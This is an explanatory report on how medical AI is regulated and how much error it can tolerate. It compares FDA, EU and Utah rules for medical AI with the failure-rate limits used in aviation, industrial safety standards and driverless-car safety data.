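The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* has no legal force. The agency's page for the paper states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not address whether the FDA would need new legal powers. The comment period closed on 19 October 2026, and the FDA plans to use the responses to develop guidance. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could take months or years. The law firm also notes that the FDA has not explained what evidence each position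 on its grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing US device classes.

Reports differ on whether the FDA has authorised a generative AI device. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that none of the more than 1,500 authorised devices with AI is a generative AI device. But Innolitics points to a product from the company UpDoc that uses an LLM under a clinician's supervision, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. The LLM handles the conversation while a fixed protocol runs underneath, which may explain why the FDA does not count the product as generative AI.

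### What Utah's pilot could reveal about errors

Utah is gradually reducing supervision of an AI system. A state-approved pilot lets Nolla Health's AI prescribe for acne without a doctor's visit, Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medications.

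A physician must approve each of the first 100 prescriptions before the patient receives it. For the next 400, the physician reviews the AI's decision afterwards. After the 500th, the physician checks only a weekly sample. The first stage can therefore protect patients from errors, while the later reviews mainly help the company and the state find them.

The table shows how likely the physician is to see at least one error, assuming errors are independent and the physician recognises all of them.

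| AI's true error rate | Chance of an error in the first 100 | Chance of an error in the first 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

The first stage would almost certainly expose a system that makes one error in every 20 prescriptions, but could easily miss one that makes one in every 100. By the 3/n rule, 100 prescriptions without an error show only that the error rate is probably below 3%. After 500, the limit falls to 0.6%, or about 1 in 170. If the physician recognises only half of the errors, the rate could still be as high as about 1.2% after a review of all 500 found no errors.

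The evidence for small groups is much weaker. If ten of the 500 patients are pregnant, finding no errors among those ten is compatible with an error rate of 26% for pregnant patients. That could matter even for skin treatments, since doctors advise against some acne creams in pregnancy.

A larger weekly sample is likely to catch errors sooner. A physician who checked 20 prescriptions a week would have a 64% chance of seeing an error in the first week if an update raised the error rate to 1 in 20. But at a rate of 1 in 1,000, the physician would need 50 weeks on average to find one. If the AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions a week, about 50 patients would have received a wrong prescription by then.

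These numbers are probably good enough for most acne treatments. If a wrong cream does about as much harm as the right one does good, the AI needs to be right only a little more than half the time to be better than nothing, and 500 prescriptions are enough to establish much higher accuracy than that. Restricting the list also prevents the most dangerous mistakes, such as giving a pregnant patient isotretinoin capsules, which can cause severe birth defects. The same stages would be far too weak for a system that prescribes blood thinners, because one undetected error in every 170 prescriptions could cause many serious bleeds.

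### Device classes and the AI Act in Europe

The European Union (EU) grades medical software under its Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 26 May 2021. Under Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in Class IIa. It moves to Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to Class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Most other software is in Class I, and its makers can usually certify it themselves. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess software in the higher classes.

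EU guidance also considers how directly the output leads to a decision, much as IMDRF does. The table compares the likely treatment of three products.

| Product | IMDRF category | United States | EU class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan analysis for acute stroke | IV | Device | III |
| Insulin calculator for patients | II, or III if patients use it alone | Device | IIb or III |
| Ranked chemotherapy options for doctors | II | Exempt if doctors can review the basis | IIa or higher |

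The US and EU differ most in the last row. US law can leave the chemotherapy software entirely to the oncologist's judgement, while the EU requires an outside assessment even though an oncologist makes the final decision. The EU approach gives patients more protection from doctors who do not check its advice, but it makes a useful product slower and more expensive to introduce.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a second set of rules, which classes AI software as high-risk if it is a medical device that must be assessed by a notified body. This includes nearly everything from Class IIa upwards. Makers of high-risk software must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and design the product so that people can oversee it. They must also state its accuracy and help the people overseeing it stay aware of automation bias. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure,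 and it does not make the duties stricter for Class III than for Class IIa.

Not all of these rules apply yet. Some devices approved under older law can stay on the market until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their class. The AI Act's high-risk duties for medical devices were originally due to start on 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028 at the latest, and in December it proposed removing medical devices from the direct scope of most of them.

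### Why general chatbots escape the classes

All these schemes classify a product largely by the purpose its maker states. IMDRF defines intended use as the manufacturer's "objective intent", as shown in its specifications, instructions and other information. The EU's device rules similarly define it by the maker's labels, instructions and advertising. A general chatbot has no single medical purpose, but people can use it for any medical task.

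An app sold to calculate insulin doses for people with diabetes is a regulated device, but a general chatbot that answers the same question probably is not, even though it may give the same dose and a mistake would be just as harmful. Commercial chatbots currently fall outside the FDA's oversight, according to MedTech Dive, and Covington notes that the discussion paper does not settle which functions count as devices. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, it stated that the service was not for diagnosis or treatment, but many people use chatbots for those purposes.

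Classifying products by their stated purpose can also discourage companies from testing them. If a company measures how well its chatbot calculates insulin doses and advertises the result, the chatbot may fall under medical device law. A competitor that makes no medical claims avoids the expense of complying, even if its chatbot answers the same questions less accurately.

Regulators still have a good reason to consider the maker's purpose. No regulator could test a general chatbot for every disease and kind of patient before allowing it on sale. Under IMDRF's rules, software for several conditions belongs in the highest category that any of them requires, so a chatbot that claimed to diagnose everything would be in Category IV. If regulators treated all chatbots that way, many companies would probably block medical questions. That would protect some people from bad advice, but it would take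 a useful source away from others who have nothing better.

The AI Act closes part of the gap. An organisation that gives a general-purpose AI system a new, high-risk purpose can take on its provider's legal duties, so a hospital that sets up an ordinary chatbot to diagnose patients could become responsible for it. This rule does not help a patient who uses the chatbot at home. The Act's separate duties for makers of general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025, mainly concern documentation, copyright and large-scale risks, and set no standard for medical answers.

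Regulators could instead consider how people are known to use a product. Companies can estimate how many health questions their chatbots receive, and OpenAI has published such figures. If many people ask a chatbot about their health, a regulator could require the company to test it on emergencies and common drug doses and publish the results, without having to approve every possible use. The tests would need to include messages written by ordinary people as well as doctors' descriptions of cases.

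## Tolerable failure rates in aviation, industry and driving

Medical regulators ask for more evidence as the possible harm grows, but they seldom set a maximum error rate. Engineers who design airliners and chemical plants do work to such limits, and often meet them by combining parts that would be too unreliable on their own.

### Aviation's scale of failures

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for makers of airliners, grades each possible failure by its effects and gives a probability that the failure should not exceed. The grade also determines how strictly the maker must develop any software involved. DO-178C, the usual standard for aircraft software, has several levels, each with objectives that the developer must achieve and document, such as testing the software against its requirements. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* lists the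 number of objectives for each level.

| Failure | Typical effects | Highest probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
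| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 |

Failures with no effect on safety, such as a broken film screen, have no limit, and their software has no objectives to meet.

The FAA traces the figure of one in a billion to work on Concorde's safety standards that the British aviation authority began in the 1960s. At the time, severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and the authority estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. It assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 different catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them, which allowed each failure once per billion flight hours. Nobody weighed the value of lives against the cost of safer aircraft to reach this figure. The FAA has kept it because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service.

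The limit is less extreme than it sounds. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation that a type of failure occurring at exactly this rate has about a 10% chance of happening at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. If the aircraft had 100 such types of failure, the fleet could expect about ten catastrophes in that time.

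### From a hazard to a required level in industry

Chemical plants, railways and machinery makers use IEC 61508, an International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard for safety functions, which are automatic actions that prevent a particular accident or limit its harm. Each function gets one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). The table gives failure rates per demand for functions that act only in an emergency and per hour for those that work continuously. It combines the ranges in an overview by the IEC (2022) with those in Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels*.

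| Level | Reduction in risk | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10 to 100 times | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 100 to 1,000 times | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

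One of the IEC's examples is a valve that must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. Suppose the vessel would burst and kill a worker about once in 10 years without the valve, and the company and its regulator would tolerate one such death in 1,500 years. The valve then has to make the accident 150 times rarer, so it may fail at most once in 150 demands, which puts it in SIL 2. If the vessel also has a separate mechanical relief valve that prevents nine out of ten bursts, the electronic valve only has to make the remaining accidents 15 times rarer, so SIL 1 is enough.

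The calculation starts from a tolerable frequency of deaths, which cannot be derived from engineering. The IEC defines tolerable risk by "the current values of society", so someone has to make a value judgement, as a hospital does when it chooses a cut-off for biopsies.

### Building a safe system from less reliable parts

The limits apply to an accident or to a whole safety function, not to each part. The FAA tells designers to assume that any single part may fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and to make sure the failure isn't catastrophic. A backup is the most familiar way to do this. If a main system fails once in a million hours, and its backup has an undetected fault one-thousandth of the time, the aircraft loses both about once in a billion hours.

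Designers can also limit what a part can do. Suppose AI software controls an insulin pump and requests a dangerously high dose once in 1,000 hours. A simple separate circuit refuses any dose above a fixed maximum, but fails once in 10,000 such requests. The patient then gets such a dose about once in 10 million hours, although the AI is no better than before. The circuit doesn't block a dose that is below the maximum but too high for that patient today, or supply a dose that the AI fails to give.

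A third method is to shut down safely when something goes wrong. A train can stop and a chemical plant can close its valves, but an aircraft in flight has to keep flying, so it needs more backups.

Multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards is correct only if they fail independently. Two independent safeguards that each fail on one demand in 1,000 would both fail on one demand in a million. But a flood, a power cut or a mistake in the shared maintenance manual could disable both at once. Engineers allow for this by assuming that some share of each safeguard's failures has a common cause. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations Easy or Difficult* (2023) includes shares of 1%, 5% and 10%.

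| Share of failures with a common cause | How often both safeguards fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1 million demands |
| 1% | About 1 in 91,000 |
| 5% | About 1 in 20,000 |
| 10% | About 1 in 9,900 |

With a share of only 5%, the pair fails at about 50 times the rate given by the simple multiplication. A third safeguard with the same weakness would hardly help, because the flood would disable it too.

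Software is especially prone to this problem because two copies of a program contain the same mistakes. Some designers have therefore had separate teams write different programs for the same task and used the majority's answer. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that tested this idea with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 7 inputs in 10,000, but several versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

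Littlewood and Strigini explain that separately written versions of a program can fail together even if their writers never influenced one another, because some inputs are difficult for everybody. The same would be true of two AI models that check each other's diagnoses. Suppose one case in ten is hard, and each model gets a random half of the hard cases wrong and all the easy ones right. Each model is then wrong in 5% of all cases, and both are wrong in a quarter of the hard cases, or 2.5% of all cases. That is ten times the 0.25% expected if their errors were independent across all cases.

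People can be a safeguard as well, but the FAA considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. A manufacturer's analysis can assume that pilots will respond correctly to a warning if they can be expected to recognise it and have time to respond, though the FAA does not accept this as a substitute for good design. The assumption failed in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Flight-control software that relied on a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down, and the pilots did not react as Boeing had expected. Congress later told the FAA to emphasise clearer documentation of failures and of pilots' response times, and the 2024 guidance does so.

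### Why testing cannot prove such low rates

By the 3/n rule, showing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours takes about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need over 340 years to log that many hours. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies of the system running at once, testers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

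Fixing bugs doesn't avoid the problem, because the remaining bugs are the ones that appear most rarely. Butler and Finelli took data from a real program and projected how its failure rate would fall as programmers removed more bugs. The programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Each repair might also introduce a new bug.

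Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by a different method. If an observer knows only that a program has run for some period without failing, there is only an even chance that it will run for as long again. Even if a developer's method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the next will succeed is 11 in 12, which is far too low to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

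For complex systems, aviation therefore relies on what the FAA calls development assurance. The developer follows a disciplined process of writing requirements, reviewing designs and testing, which is stricter when a failure would be worse. This process reduces mistakes but does not measure how many remain. Level A software has only two more objectives than Level B, although its tolerated failure rate is a hundred times lower, and nobody has shown that the extra work makes failures a hundred times rarer.

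Littlewood and Strigini objected that regulators demanded a very low failure rate but accepted evidence that could not establish it. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they found that little had improved in two decades. Industry had collected hardly any data on how well the recommended practices work, and users of IEC 61508 still disagreed about what failure rate a developer could claim after following them.

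The criticism is fair for a new program. But airliners' long safety record is good evidence that development assurance, backups and accident investigation work well together. It is weaker evidence for a new technology built differently. Littlewood and Strigini also discuss avoiding the problem by designing systems that don't need near-perfect software. British nuclear regulators did this by refusing to assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant requiring more protection needed a separate safeguard.

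### How aviation is fitting AI in

Machine learning makes development assurance harder, because developers normally trace each piece of software back to a written requirement, and a trained model's behaviour comes largely from its data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA (2026), described its approach in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September. It distinguishes four levels of AI:

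- **Level 0:** the AI gathers or analyses information without any link to a decision.
- **Level 1:** it helps a person to understand a situation or make a decision.
- **Level 2:** it makes decisions or acts by itself under a person's oversight.
- **Level 3:** it operates with little or no human intervention at the time.

These levels describe how people and the AI divide the work, not how much harm an error would do. A Level 1 assistant that recommends a runway could contribute to a fatal accident if a tired pilot accepts its advice. EASA therefore also wants the amount of evidence to depend on the safety risk and how much people rely on the system. An AI tool may not need its own approval if someone fully and independently verifies all its output. If people use its output in safety work without that check, the tool has to qualify to a standard that matches the risk. EASA adds that putting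 a person "in the loop" is not enough by itself.

EASA is still preparing the rules. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly to apply the EU's AI Act to aviation. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would fit this framework into the regulations for each area of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released draft technical guidance, which was open for comment until 12 August. The draft covers Level 3 for the first time, including operations with no person present.

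Standards bodies are doing similar work for industry and road vehicles. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety published in January 2024, divides AI into three groups: AI that existing safety standards can cover, AI that needs additional methods, and AI for which no adequate methods are known. ISO and IEC then began work on a fuller specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. A related document for road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, followed in December 2024.

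### Driverless cars and the human benchmark

Companies that run driverless cars mostly argue that the cars are safe by comparing their crashes with those of human drivers. This standard is much easier to meet than aviation's because people crash often. It is also easier to test, at least for common crashes.

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, has published the most data. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who work for the company, compared its crashes over 56.7 million miles with estimates for human drivers on the same types of road in the same places (*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, 2025). The cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. Injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions were 96% less common (confidence interval 87 to 99%). By September 2025 the cars had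 driven 127 million miles without a human driver, and Waymo's website reported about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

Waymo produced both comparisons, although it took its crash data from reports that companies must file with the US government. The human figures are less certain, because many minor crashes go unreported and researchers have to estimate how many. Underreporting matters much less for serious injuries, where the difference is also large. The results come from a few cities, mostly with mild weather, and may not apply elsewhere.

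The average used as the human benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking. The headline figures therefore overstate how much safer a self-driving car is for a passenger who would otherwise take a new taxi with a sober driver.

Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison between self-driving fleets and human drivers. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock put the American rate at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They calculated that a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe. A fleet with the average death rate would have a 25% chance of driving 127 million miles without a death.

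A good average can also hide a strange, repeated mistake. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. Human drivers do this too, but a fault in shared software can affect every car in the fleet. In 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise hit a pedestrian whom a human driver had knocked into its path. It stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Pulling over is normally safe after a crash, but the car had not recognised that she was underneath.

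### What hospitals can and cannot copy

Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that human surgeons make enough mistakes that a moderately reliable robot could reduce the risk to patients. Human performance is therefore often a reasonable benchmark for AI in medicine, but where AI only advises, doctors who use it should be compared with doctors who don't.

Hospitals can also start from the accident, as engineers do, and estimate how often it would get past their safeguards. Suppose a hospital's AI drafts 100,000 prescriptions a year, and one in 1,000 contains a dangerous overdose. Software that checks doses against fixed limits misses one overdose in 100, and a pharmacist misses one in five of the rest. If these failures are independent, one dangerous overdose reaches a patient every five years on average. The hospital can then decide whether this is tolerable, and which safeguard to improve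 if it isn't.

The fixed limits and the pharmacist probably won't fail independently. A dose that is normal for most adults but too high for a patient with failing kidneys gets past the limits, and it also looks ordinary to a pharmacist who hasn't seen the patient's blood results. If the pharmacist misses half of these doses, an overdose reaches a patient every two years. Showing the pharmacist the kidney results would be the best remedy because it removes the shared cause. Hospitals should also measure how many errors the pharmacist catches instead of assuming, as aircraft makers are allowed to, that a person will respond correctly.

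The exact failure rates transfer less well, because a wrong recommendation is harder to define than a failed part. A valve either opens within two seconds or doesn't, but specialists may disagree about whether advice to postpone an operation was sensible, and it may have been sensible even if the patient dies. In NOHARM, an error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it so, and a different rule would have produced a different rate of severe errors from the same answers.

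Wrong advice from an AI is also harder to detect than an accident. A burst pressure vessel is obvious at once, but a missed cancer may not come to light for years, and the doctor may never learn that the AI's advice was wrong. A hospital that has recorded no harm from AI may therefore have missed some, whereas an airline can count its accidents with confidence.

Patients also differ more than flights do. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability depends on where people use it, and that testers can't yet predict its reliability in one setting from results in another. An error rate measured in healthy adults at a city clinic may be badly wrong for frail patients on a ward. Medicine also doesn't always have a safe fallback like stopping a train. When an AI system declines to answer, the patient is still just as ill, and clinicians may then miss treatments they would have given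 without AI.

In one respect, medical AI is easier to test than flight software. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives only one input a day, testers running ten inputs a second could prove its reliability in about 16 months. A medical AI system could likewise answer 30,000 test questions within days, but establishing the right answers would take longer. Littlewood and Strigini also argued in 2011, about software in general, that when computers make testing cheap, confidence in the results depends on whether testers can reliably tell a correct output from a wrong one.
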